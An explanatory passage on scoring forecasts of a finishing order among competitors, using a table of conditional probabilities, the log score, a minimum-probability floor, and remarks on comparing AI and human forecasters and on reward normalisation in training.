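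| Finishes first | Chance | Second place if so | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | B 70%, C 30% | A, B, C 35%; A, C, B 15% |
| B | 30% | A 60%, C 40% | B, A, C 18%; B, C, A 12% |
| C | 20% | A 50%, B 50% | C, A, B 10%; C, B, A 10% |

Unlike the Plackett–Luce model, this form can express any belief about the order, because the forecaster can choose the second-place chances separately for each winner. The log score suits it well because people can see how much each step contributed. If the final order is B, A, C, for example, the score is log 0.30 + log 0.60. To prevent scores of minus infinity, the organiser can require at least 0.1% on every order. A forecaster who thinks four of the six orders are impossible then loses only about 0.004 in expected score.

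An AI forecaster can return the six probabilities directly, in one answer so that they add up to 100%. The same score and the same minimum should apply to it as to people, or the results won't be comparable. Developers who train a model on this score should leave out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, which would remove the incentive to forecast honestly. The organiser should likewise pay people and developers in proportion to their scores, not their ranks.

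With ten labs, the place probabilities are better if the whole order matters, but a short list of likely winners is enough if only first place matters.
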